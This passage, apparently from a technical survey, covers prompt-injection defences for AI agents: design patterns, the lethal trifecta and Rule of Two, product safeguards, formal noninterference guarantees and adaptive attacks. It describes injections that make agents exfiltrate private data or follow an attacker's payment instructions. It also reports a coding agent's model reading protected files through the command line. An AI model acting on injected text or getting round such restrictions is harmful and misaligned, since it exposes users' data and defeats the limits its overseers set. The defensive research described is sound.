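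*Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and must answer in a narrow format. Ordinary code, or a model that sees only the checked answers, then combines them. For example, an agent that collects this month's invoices can ask one model per file whether the file is an invoice, then email the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker can still write a file that gets included, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. This pattern doesn't suit tasks that require reading documents together, such as finding two invoices that contradict each other.

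The list also includes the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach, listed as *code-then-execute*. In both, the planning model doesn't see the data, so it may not detect that a search has returned the wrong file. In code-then-execute, the model must also account for every branch of the task when it writes the program.

*Context minimisation* addresses injections in the user's own message, which the other patterns mostly don't prevent. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to get a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The program then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. Deleting the message prevents the model from following the injected text when it writes the reply, but also removes any harmless request that the query left out, such as a preference for a short answer.

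Several of these patterns require an answer format too restricted to hold an instruction, but it's not always clear how restricted it must be. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as the paper, wonders whether even 30 characters are safe, since a function's name could suggest a harmful command.

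### Designs for a file assistant

One of the paper's ten applications is an assistant that manages files on the user's computer. A typical request is to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into a folder called Taxes. The attacker can write the names and contents of some files and wants to run commands or steal data.

An assistant with full access to the command line can do everything the user asks, but instructions injected into any file it reads could make it run arbitrary commands. It might also delete files by mistake. Asking the user to approve each command is tiresome and not very effective, because many users cannot interpret the commands and an attacker can make a harmful one look ordinary.

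With the action-selector pattern, the model never sees a file, so injections in files cannot reach it. But it also cannot recognise a tax document by its contents, which was the reason for using a language model. With plan-then-execute, the assistant could commit to just two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that these are still enough for a theft, because an injection could make the assistant search for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

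They prefer a design that combines map-reduce with the Dual LLM pattern. The assistant starts an isolated model for each file, and that model may answer only yes or no. The assistant then moves the files marked "yes" without reading them. It would also need to refer to them by number, since the attacker can write file names. A hostile file can then change only the answer about itself, so at worst that file ends up in the wrong place. The design works because this task can be divided into one question per file, which isn't possible for some requests.

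### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

People who connect existing tools to an agent usually can't redesign the agent, but they can apply a simple test from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then place an instruction in the untrusted content telling the agent to send him the private data. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails even when the model obeys the instruction.

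The combination arises easily because many people connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can see the whole set. One connector can also supply all three properties. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three to remove in most cases, although a link, an image or a request for a web page can carry data out.

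Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's version because it also covers changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a file.

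Meta applies the rule to several imagined agents. A travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private details must get approval before it books or pays, and may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources. A research assistant can browse freely, but only in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent may change a company's production systems if a filter admits only data from trusted authors. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For instance, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems.

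### Both rules applied to an email assistant

The table applies the two rules to five versions of an email assistant. Meta discusses some of these versions, and the others show where the rules differ.

| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail and writes to anyone | all three present | needs supervision | forward private mail to the attacker |
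| Reads all mail and can delete it, but has no outside channel | avoided | needs supervision | delete an urgent message |
| Reads all mail and writes only to colleagues | avoided | satisfied | send a colleague a false request |
| Reads mail only from trusted senders and writes to anyone | avoided | satisfied | act through a trusted sender's hijacked account |
| Uses a test mailbox with no private data and writes to anyone | avoided | satisfied | send spam or fraudulent messages |

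The version that can delete mail passes Willison's test, which covers only data theft. It breaks Meta's rule because a mailbox is sensitive and deleting mail changes it.

The version that writes only to coworkers passes both, but an attacker can still use it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating mail inside an organisation as safe, because an injected message could ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The coworker would see a normal message from someone they know. Restricting the assistant to trusted senders prevents strangers from attacking this way, but the user then gets no help with mail from new customers.

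Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marked as safe the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things. He notes that this pair can do harm without private data, as in the last row of the table, and adds that an exception for it would make the rule less simple. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a similar warning from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the security organisation OWASP. Fogel called both rules helpful for limiting damage but said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties.

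The objection is correct if an agent with only two of the three properties is taken to be safe. But Meta presents the rule only as a way to avoid the most severe consequences, and says that it does not cover lesser ones such as misinformation in the agent's answer. Even those could be costly with an email assistant, because a summary that gives a false account number for a supplier can lead the user to pay the attacker.

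The properties can also be hard to count correctly. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, and loading those images when the user opened the message could reveal data. A reviewer who didn't recognize this as outside communication would count two properties instead of three.

### Limits on sites and network access

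Google's Chrome browser includes an agent that visits websites and fills in forms for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the agent's safeguards, some of which are fixed rules and some of which depend on models.

| What Chrome checks | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Which sites the agent may use for a task | a model judges relevance without seeing web content; the browser enforces the result |
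| Web addresses that the model has composed | fixed rule: only known, public addresses |
| Visits to certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones | fixed list; the user must confirm |
| Signing in with a saved password | the user must confirm; the model has no direct access to the password |
| Purchases, payments and messages | the agent tries to recognise them, then asks the user |
| Whether an action serves the user's request | a separate model, the User Alignment Critic |
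| Whether a page contains an injection | a classifier |

The limit on sites is the closest to a control layer. The browser hides content from the model if it comes from a site that is not on the task's list, even if it is an advert inside a permitted page. The full design has separate lists for sites the agent may read and sites it may act on, but the first release used a single list. A hijacked agent could still carry data between two permitted sites.

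The critic receives a description of each proposed action but no raw web content. Parker says the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. It is still a different kind of defence, because Chrome's planning model reads web pages and the critic judges each action instead of applying a policy. An injection may also have already affected the planning model's choice of action, so an attacker might influence the critic indirectly through the description.

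*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same critic and site limits, along with data-loss rules that let a company block transfers of sensitive data by employees and their agents. An agent also cannot open data that the employee has no right to see.

Anthropic uses fixed network rules in several products. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. An injection therefore could not make Claude put private data into a new address and visit it. But in July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could use the links on its pages to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

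Lists of permitted domains have had similar gaps. The software enforced the lists as written, but they included destinations that an attacker could use. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general office agent, allows outgoing traffic only to certain domains by default. PromptArmor found that these included Anthropic's own file service, so an injection could upload the user's files to an attacker's account. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests.

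### Sandboxes and separate credentials

Antigravity also refused to open certain protected files through its file tools, but its model found a way to read them through the command line. A *sandbox* avoids this problem by limiting the whole process the agent runs in, whichever tool it uses. According to a sponsored article in SC Media, Claude Code has a sandbox in which the core of the operating system, without involving a model, enforces limits on file and network access, but users have to switch it on.

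A sandbox does not restrict what the agent does with the access it needs for its work. If the agent holds a password and can reach the internet, it can send the password to someone else. One remedy is to keep passwords in a separate program that adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees them. This still fails if the agent can write the request and direct it to an attacker's server. A stricter version lets the agent choose only a named operation and its parameters, while the separate program sets the address and builds the request.

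An agent with the right password may still use it for something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore tells companies to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds.

Fogel describes two further ways these limits fail. In some attacks, the list of approved commands already contained the ones the attacker needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, so the sandbox settings have to be stored where the agent cannot write.

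### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk, such as those who handle very sensitive data. The mode disables certain tools by fixed rule, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that the mode also switches off Agent Mode and Deep Research, prevents file downloads and keeps web images out of ordinary replies.

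Of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, Lockdown Mode restricts outside communication and leaves the private data and untrusted content in place. OpenAI acknowledges in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Accuracy therefore still depends on the model. According to an OpenAI statement in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, data could also escape through apps that the user has left connected or through unforeseen combinations of features.

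The mode began reaching personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. Willison praises it because its limits don't rely on a model that an attacker could mislead. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Chrome and many other products ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Anthropic has moved away from this in Claude Code, its coding agent. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in *auto mode*, in which a model reviews the agent's actions so that the user gets fewer confirmation requests.

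To compare auto mode with human confirmation, Anthropic gave each of 1,053 paid developers one clearly dangerous command to approve or refuse. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, far more than the developers refused. This supports replacing routine confirmations with auto mode, but a fixed rule against such a command would have blocked it every time.

In a second test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The result reflects the models' own resistance as well as the review. With 72 scenarios, it is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4% of scenarios. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could recognise a harmful software package if a project's instructions presented it as a routine step.

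### Label tracking in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft has come closest to the designs described in earlier sections. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES.

The announcement's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger files a report instructing the agent to read a file of secrets and publish it in a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment. FIDES would also block an attempt to change a file, because the developer has barred calls to the file-writing tool whenever untrusted text is in the context. The developer can choose whether a blocked call returns an error or goes to the user for approval.

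By default, the framework also hides untrusted results in variables, as the research version does. Fixed rules govern the labels and the checks on tool calls, but a summary's content still depends on the quarantined model.

According to the announcement, FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, which is safer against injections. With either default, if a developer forgets to label a source of private data, FIDES treats that data as public and does not apply its rule against leaks. The documentation also describes FIDES as experimental and available only for Python.

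Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second integration, in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The integration is experimental, and users have to turn it on with a hidden setting. It keeps one label for the whole context, like the basic planner in the FIDES research, and enforces policies for some of GitHub's tools but not yet for tools from other suppliers.

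The labels come from GitHub's MCP server, which can mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Once the context contains both untrusted and private data, a policy stops the agent from posting publicly, which blocks the lethal trifecta while the agent runs. An agent that works with only public or only private repositories can finish without interruption. The labels are coarse, since a private repository may contain text that an outsider wrote.

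Microsoft's sample policy for sending Teams messages resembles the looser rules that Costa and colleagues used to evaluate FIDES, but it prompts the user when a message satisfies neither rule.

### Whether any mainstream product has a CaMeL-style layer

The sponsored SC Media article from August 2026 claims that no mainstream *agent harness* (the program that runs a model in a loop with tools) had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

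This was out of date as a statement about the whole field, because Microsoft had released FIDES in Agent Framework three months earlier. Microsoft says that agents configured to use FIDES support the Dual LLM pattern. However, Agent Framework is a toolkit for developers, while the article names finished agents. Among finished agents, Copilot CLI has label tracking, but only as an experiment with partial coverage.

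The article's claim about CaMeL itself is better supported. None of the products described here has the privileged model write a complete program that an interpreter runs with tags on every value. Chrome's critic uses the idea of a model isolated from web content, but Google does not describe it as tracking where each value came from. As of October 2026, developers can add a layer closely related to CaMeL by switching on experimental Microsoft code, while the standard settings of ChatGPT, Claude Code and Chrome rely on both narrower fixed limits and models' judgement.

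## What the security guarantees prove and leave out

Unlike a benchmark score, which covers only the attacks tested, a formal guarantee covers every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but only if its assumptions hold. Researchers use three such guarantees for control layers: control-flow integrity, explicit secrecy and noninterference. They restrict different things, so a system can satisfy one and violate another.

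### Control-flow integrity

In software security, control-flow integrity means that a running program can follow only the paths a policy allows. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. They define a plan as a program that uses the results of earlier steps to determine which tools the agent calls and in what order. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

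In symbols, let t be the trusted information, x the untrusted data that the tools return, and P(t) the plan. The property requires that

calls(t, x) ∈ paths(P(t)) for every x

where calls(t, x) is the sequence of tool calls the agent makes. The attacker controls x, so he can still influence which path the agent takes. That is enough for some attacks, known as branch steering.

How much this guarantee protects depends on the plan. If the plan is a single payment with no conditions, the attacker has nothing to choose. But when a user told CaMeL's model to follow the instructions in a file, the model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, which satisfies the definition but stops almost no attacks.

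Control-flow integrity also does not cover the arguments of tool calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore call an agent *CaMeL-secure* if it has control-flow integrity and enforces a policy on the data in every call. With an empty policy, CaMeL-security is the same as control-flow integrity. Both definitions apply to single agents and to groups, and a group can lack control-flow integrity even if each member has it.

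### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

The other two properties concern secrets. Both compare two versions of the agent's data, d₁ and d₂, that have the same public part but may contain different secrets. The notation d₁ ≈ d₂ means that an outsider who sees only the public part cannot tell them apart.

*Noninterference* requires that if the agent runs once on each version, the public results also agree:

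d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

*Explicit secrecy* is the property that Costa and colleagues claim for label tracking of the kind FIDES uses. To test it, record the steps the agent takes on d₁ and call their combined effect on the data g. Then apply exactly the same steps to d₂:

d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

This has to hold for every g that a run can produce. The steps stay fixed when the secret changes, whereas under noninterference a different secret may also change the agent's steps.

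In a short example program, the bank balance is secret, and the email counts as public because the shop can read it.

```python
balance = read_balance()
if balance > 1000:
    send_email(to=shop, body="yes")
else:
    send_email(to=shop, body="no")
```

Suppose the balance is 1,500. The program takes the first branch, and its effect g is to send "yes". The same steps applied to a balance of 500 still send "yes", because the email's text does not contain the balance. Explicit secrecy therefore holds. But if the program runs from the start with a balance of 500, it sends "no". The shop can see the difference, so the program violates noninterference.

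The table compares this program with two variants that send something else. All three follow a plan that the privileged model wrote from the user's request.

| What the program sends | Control-flow integrity | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balance itself | satisfied | violated | violated |
| "yes" or "no", depending on the balance | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
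| "hello" in both branches | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Costa and colleagues call noninterference a stronger property than explicit secrecy. This is true for most programs, but some satisfy noninterference and still violate explicit secrecy. For example, a program could read a secret that is either 0 or 1, send the secret if it is 1, and otherwise send the number 1. The recipient always gets 1 and learns nothing about the secret, so noninterference holds. But one branch copies the secret into the message, which violates explicit secrecy.

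Control-flow integrity does not fit in this order, since a fixed plan can send out any secret it handles. It is closer to a form of noninterference that concerns trust, which requires that changing untrusted inputs never changes a result labelled trusted. This form of noninterference forbids an attacker's email from deciding whether a trusted action happens, while control-flow integrity allows it if the plan makes the action depend on the email. But it lets an agent make up new steps after reading the email, which control-flow integrity forbids, as long as everything that follows carries the untrusted label.

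### Implicit flows and why FIDES accepts them

When the program sends the shop "yes" or "no" depending on the balance, the shop learns something about the balance even though the program never copied it into the message. This is an *implicit flow*, in which a condition on a secret determines whether or how the program sets another value. In an *explicit flow*, the program copies the secret or calculates with it directly, such as by putting the balance in the email.

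Costa and colleagues accept implicit flows in FIDES because they consider a ban too restrictive. In an agent that plans step by step, almost everything that happens after the model reads a secret may depend on it, so a ban would in effect forbid any tool call with public effects after any call that might have read secret data. An agent that had checked the user's private calendar could not then post a message in a public channel, even one the user had dictated word for word, because the decision to post might reflect something in the calendar. Costa and colleagues note that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise.

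The drawback is that someone who can see the agent's tool calls may infer a little from its choices. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but twenty answers, each about a different threshold, are enough to pick out one balance among about a million. An attacker who had taken over the planning model would have reason to ask such a series of questions, unlike an agent doing honest work, and Garby and colleagues warn that leaks through control flow can be made efficient. In that case, FIDES depends on its other policy, which blocks consequential actions once the conversation is untrusted. FIDES's formal model also leaves out leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

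Garby and colleagues also criticise the exception that lets a FIDES policy accept true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. They find each exception defensible, but say that an auditor reviewing a particular run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak. At one point they credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, although Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for its treatment of secrets.

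### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues argue that agents can have noninterference and still be useful. Their *LLMbda calculus*, published in 2026, is a very small programming language designed for proving things about agent programs. Its basic operations act on a conversation with a language model:

- **send** adds a prompt to the conversation.
- **recv** gets the model's reply and, if the reply is code, runs it.
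- **fork** carries out some steps in a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the result.
- **clear** empties the conversation.

With these operations, a programmer can write an ordinary agent loop, a quarantined model or a CaMeL-style planner as a program in the same language. For example, a quarantined model is a prompt sent in a forked and cleared conversation. Theorems about the language therefore cover all these designs, including agents that write and run their own code.

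Every value in LLMbda has a label. The conversation has one too, and it is at least as restrictive as the label of anything sent to the conversation. The interpreter also keeps a *program-counter label*, which records the labels of the conditions that led to the current step. Anything the program computes inside a branch gets a label at least this restrictive, so in the example above both "yes" and "no" would count as secret. If a program tries to add a prompt to a public conversation because of a secret condition, the interpreter stops the run.

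### What the noninterference theorem states

The theorem's full name is *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. It compares probabilities because language models generate text partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the data is identical. It also allows for runs that produce no result, whether they never finish or the interpreter stops them.

Take two starting points that look the same to an observer. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that a run from each of them ends with the observer seeing outcome q. The theorem guarantees a single set of numbers ω(q), adding up to at most 1, such that

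μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q

Suppose an agent sends one of two public emails, and only the balance differs between the runs:

| Outcome | Low balance (μ) | High balance (ν) | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Email B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No result | 0 | 0.2 | |

These probabilities satisfy the condition, because the two runs differ only in how often the second one fails to finish. If the high balance led to email A with probability 0.3 and email B with probability 0.7, ω would have to be at least 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. These minimums add up to 1.3, so the theorem rules this case out.

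The theorem also limits how much an observer can learn. The statistical distance between μ and ν, which measures how well someone could tell them apart, is at most the average probability of no result, which is 0.1 in the table. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be equal.

The proof uses a modified version of the language that substitutes a dummy value for any computation as soon as it depends on a secret. Since the modified version never uses the secret, it gives the same outcomes for both starting points. Garby and colleagues show that each of these outcomes is at least as likely as in the real language, so the modified version supplies the ω that the theorem needs. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The interpreter that calls the language model is also written in Lean, and they proved that its results match the language's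 definition. They believe the interpreter is the first agent program of its kind.

The theorem holds even if the model follows injected instructions, but it assumes that the model's replies depend only on the conversation it receives. It therefore does not cover a hosted model that carries hidden memory from one conversation to another. Garby and colleagues also identify a larger gap, which is that their language treats tools and data sources as part of the program. This suits a simulated bank but not a real one, which has its own software and other customers.

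Strict noninterference for trust would rule out many ordinary tasks, so LLMbda has an **endorse** operation that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. For example, a program can endorse a category chosen from a fixed list in a quarantined conversation, much as a FIDES policy can accept such an answer. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted data. The theorem does not protect against false data, and the language does not prevent a planner from endorsing everything.

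### Two leaks in CaMeL's implementation

CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Its developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues studied its interpreter and found two ways secrets can get past the tags.

The simpler case involves a branch that the program does not take. It is an old problem, which Garby and colleagues trace to work from 1974. A simplified version looks like this:

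```python
rich = True
if balance <= 1000:
    rich = False
```

If the balance is 500, the program changes `rich`, and CaMeL marks the new value as secret. If the balance is 1,500, the program skips the assignment and `rich` keeps its public tag, even though its value reveals that the balance is above 1,000. CaMeL would then refuse to send an email that depended directly on the balance, but would allow one that depended on `rich`.

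The other leak comes from retries. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that prompts the privileged model for a new program whenever one fails. CaMeL doesn't track data through the loop, so each attempt starts without any tags, even though it depends on earlier ones. If a secret determines whether a policy blocks an attempt, the outcome reveals one bit of it. LLMbda's theorem also allows one such bit to leak per run, but CaMeL's loop can leak another with each retry until the whole secret is revealed.

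Neither leak gives an outsider direct control. The privileged model writes the program before it sees any untrusted data, so an attacker cannot directly insert a suitable condition. The retry loop is probably the more serious leak, because text in an email or a file can make a program fail. A third flaw, which Garby and colleagues mention only in a footnote, may matter more for prompt injection. When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result counts as trusted. A policy that requires a trusted message could then accept one containing an attacker's words.

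*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original CaMeL paper demonstrated two leaks, one through an indirect dependency and one through errors that an attacker triggers, and acknowledged that CaMeL is vulnerable to both. CaMeL removes untrusted text from error messages to limit the damage from retries, but the message still shows the privileged model that an attempt failed.

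CaMeL's developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 criticism, and there appears to be no list of affected versions. Later systems that run their plans on CaMeL's interpreter, such as CaMeLoT, probably have the same flaws unless their developers have changed the interpreter.

### Practising on artificial data

Garby and colleagues solved the retry problem in their own agent, Randori, by moving the retries to before the agent has any real data. The privileged model writes a program, tests it on an artificial bank account, and corrects it until it works. The program then runs only once on the real account. The error messages from the test runs contain no secrets and no attacker's text.

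The evaluation of Randori ran each of the 16 tasks in the banking part of AgentDojo three times. The model wrote its program before seeing any outside data and could include endorsements in it.

| Model | Tasks completed, with endorsement | Tasks completed, without endorsement | Successful attacks, with endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | not reported | 2 of 432 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
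| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, whether it used GPT-5.2 or MiMo-v2.5. The comparison with Randori is uneven, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its endorsements permit transfers that CaMeL would block. Without endorsement, Randori's lead on MiMo-v2.5 shrinks to 26 tasks against 18, which is within the margin of error for so few tasks.

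In both successful attacks, the attacker replaced the contents of a file that held instructions for a payment. The program had endorsed those contents, so the payment followed the attacker's instructions. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but a legitimate payment would fail too. The same kind of attack also got past CaMeL in DeepMind's evaluation.

The results weaken the argument that noninterference stops most useful work, at least for agents that write their program first. The results don't resolve Costa and colleagues' objection for agents that plan step by step, because the model that has read the secret also chooses every later action.

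### What every guarantee assumes

All these guarantees begin with "if". Five conditions apply to nearly every control layer:

- **The labels are correct.** Narisetty and colleagues say that none of the systems they reviewed specifies in enough detail how data gets its first label. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. In that case, the guarantee is only as good as the classifier.
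- **The policies are correct and cover every tool that can do harm.** LLMbda can prove that an untrusted value never loses its label, but a payment tool without a check will still accept it.
- **The user's request is honest.** Otherwise, control-flow integrity protects a plan that the attacker influenced.
- **The tool descriptions are trustworthy.** The planning model reads them before it writes anything, so a malicious supplier could put an instruction there.
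- **The interpreter does what its definition requires.** CaMeL's handling of inserted text shows how one small rule can break the chain of tags. LLMbda has a proof for its interpreter, but not for the network software that connects it to the model.

Even when all five hold, the guarantees cover what the agent does with its tools, not whether its answers are true. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded this problem.

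### An adaptive attack on Progent

Tests can show whether a theorem's assumptions hold under attack, though they can't confirm the theorem itself. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested control layers too gently, mostly with attacks written before the defence existed. Defences inside the model once looked strong on such tests too, but when other researchers adapted their attacks to each of twelve such defences, most failed more than 90% of the time.

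They therefore tested Progent with an attack designed for it. Progent uses a language model to update its rules, and the attack tried to persuade that model to permit the harmful call. Progent ran in its default configuration, in which updates could widen permissions as well as narrow them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both ran the agent and wrote the rules.

The researchers took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined each task with every attack goal in its setting, and ran each combination three times. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

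| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It did worse on average than the standard attack, probably because wording meant to persuade the rule writer was less effective on the agent. In banking it did better, with about four more successes in 216 runs. The office setting doesn't test Progent, since the small model ignored the injections there even without a defence. The results varied little between the three repetitions, but these used the same tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on others.

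With such a small model, protection cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that is building such security tools, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They say the result is consistent with control layers being harder to defeat than trained models, but does not prove it. They did not test attacks that use only calls the rules already allow, or attacks that a computer optimises with access to the model's internals. Testing the first kind would reveal more, because Progent's rules cannot stop a harmful call that they permit.

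### A trained defence against a planner and reader

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared a defence inside the model with a simplified version of CaMeL. The agent held a secret token and had to summarise a web page. The hostile version of the page was designed to make the agent send the token to an outside address. The token was fake and the tools only recorded what the agent asked for, so nothing could leak. An attack counted as successful only if the agent tried to send the token when the page was hostile but not when it was clean.

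The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. GPT-4o never revealed the token when the page contained a plain request for it. When the same request was worded to look like a routine part of the task, GPT-4o complied in 40% of trials, including every trial for two of the eight versions.

Rahman and Kim compared the defences on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The trained defence, SecAlign, teaches a model to ignore instructions in a separate channel reserved for untrusted data. The CaMeL-style defence split the work between a planner and a reader. The planner held the token and chose the tool call but had no access to the page, which the reader summarised without access to the token. Rahman and Kim also tested a list of permitted destinations.

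| Defence | Successful disguised attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for the page, no special training | 38.8% |
| Separate channel and SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader | 0% |
| List of permitted destinations | 0% |

The order of the first three rows means little because each figure comes from a single run, and elsewhere in the study two runs of the same test produced 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials. But all three figures are far above zero. SecAlign was working as designed, since it stopped a simple injection in all 20 trials, while the untrained model obeyed every time. Its resistance did not extend to disguised requests in an agent with tools, a use its developers had not trained it for.

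The zeros for the other two defences follow from their design. A reader without the token can't reveal it, and a list of allowed destinations blocks every unlisted address, including legitimate ones. Rahman and Kim say this and regard the planner's mistakes as the more informative measure. On the plainly worded attacks, they report no leaks in 100 trials in one place and one planner mistake in another.

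The test was also easy for the CaMeL-style design. The agent made only one decision, which the planner could make without any information from the page. The agent produced an adequate summary in nine of ten clean runs, but tasks that take an address or an amount from untrusted text would have been much harder. The design had no interpreter, tags or policies, so the experiment tested only the separation of the two models, not the parts of CaMeL that protect the data flow.

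Rahman and Kim also tried a filter that searched outgoing messages for the token. When the attacks made GPT-4o write the token in a different form, the filter reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved filter stopped every form its developers had anticipated, but 33.3% of attacks using other forms succeeded. The list of destinations does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on what the message contains.

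## Agents that operate a computer screen

The agents described so far call tools such as `send_email`, and a control layer can determine from the tool's name and arguments what is about to happen. A *computer-use agent* works through the graphical interface instead. It looks at a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then looks at a new screenshot. It can use almost any program this way, including the many that offer no tools for agents, but it is much harder to protect.

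### Why clicks are hard to control

A computer-use agent looks at the screen before each action because the screen's contents are unpredictable. The browser may be open or closed, and a cookie notice may cover the button the agent needs. But almost any screenshot of a web page can also contain adverts, reviews or messages that outsiders wrote. CaMeL's planning model never reads such text, which seems to rule out looking at the screen.

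A click also has no fixed meaning. `click(246, 1023)` might open an email or delete it, depending on what is at that position. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *semantic gap*. A useful policy concerns purchases or messages, but the software that has to enforce it receives only coordinates. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that conventional computers have layers for this purpose, which agents lack. For example, the operating system controls which files a browser can write to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website.

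Blocking particular actions doesn't solve the problem, because there are many ways to reach the same page. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from going directly to a website, it reached the site through a search engine.

### One plan for everything the screen might show

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to computer use with a planner that never sees the screen. They argue that although a screen can be in countless states, the ones that matter at any given step are predictable enough to plan for. Their method is called NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action), and it works as follows:

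1. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request, with a branch for each situation it expects.
2. When the program needs to know what is on the screen, it asks a quarantined vision model for a description. It can also read the page structure, the browser's own list of the text, buttons and links on the page.
3. A function called `verify_hypothesis` gives a quarantined model this description and a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The model's instructions are fixed, and it can answer only OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
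4. CaMeL's interpreter uses the answer to select a branch that is already in the program.
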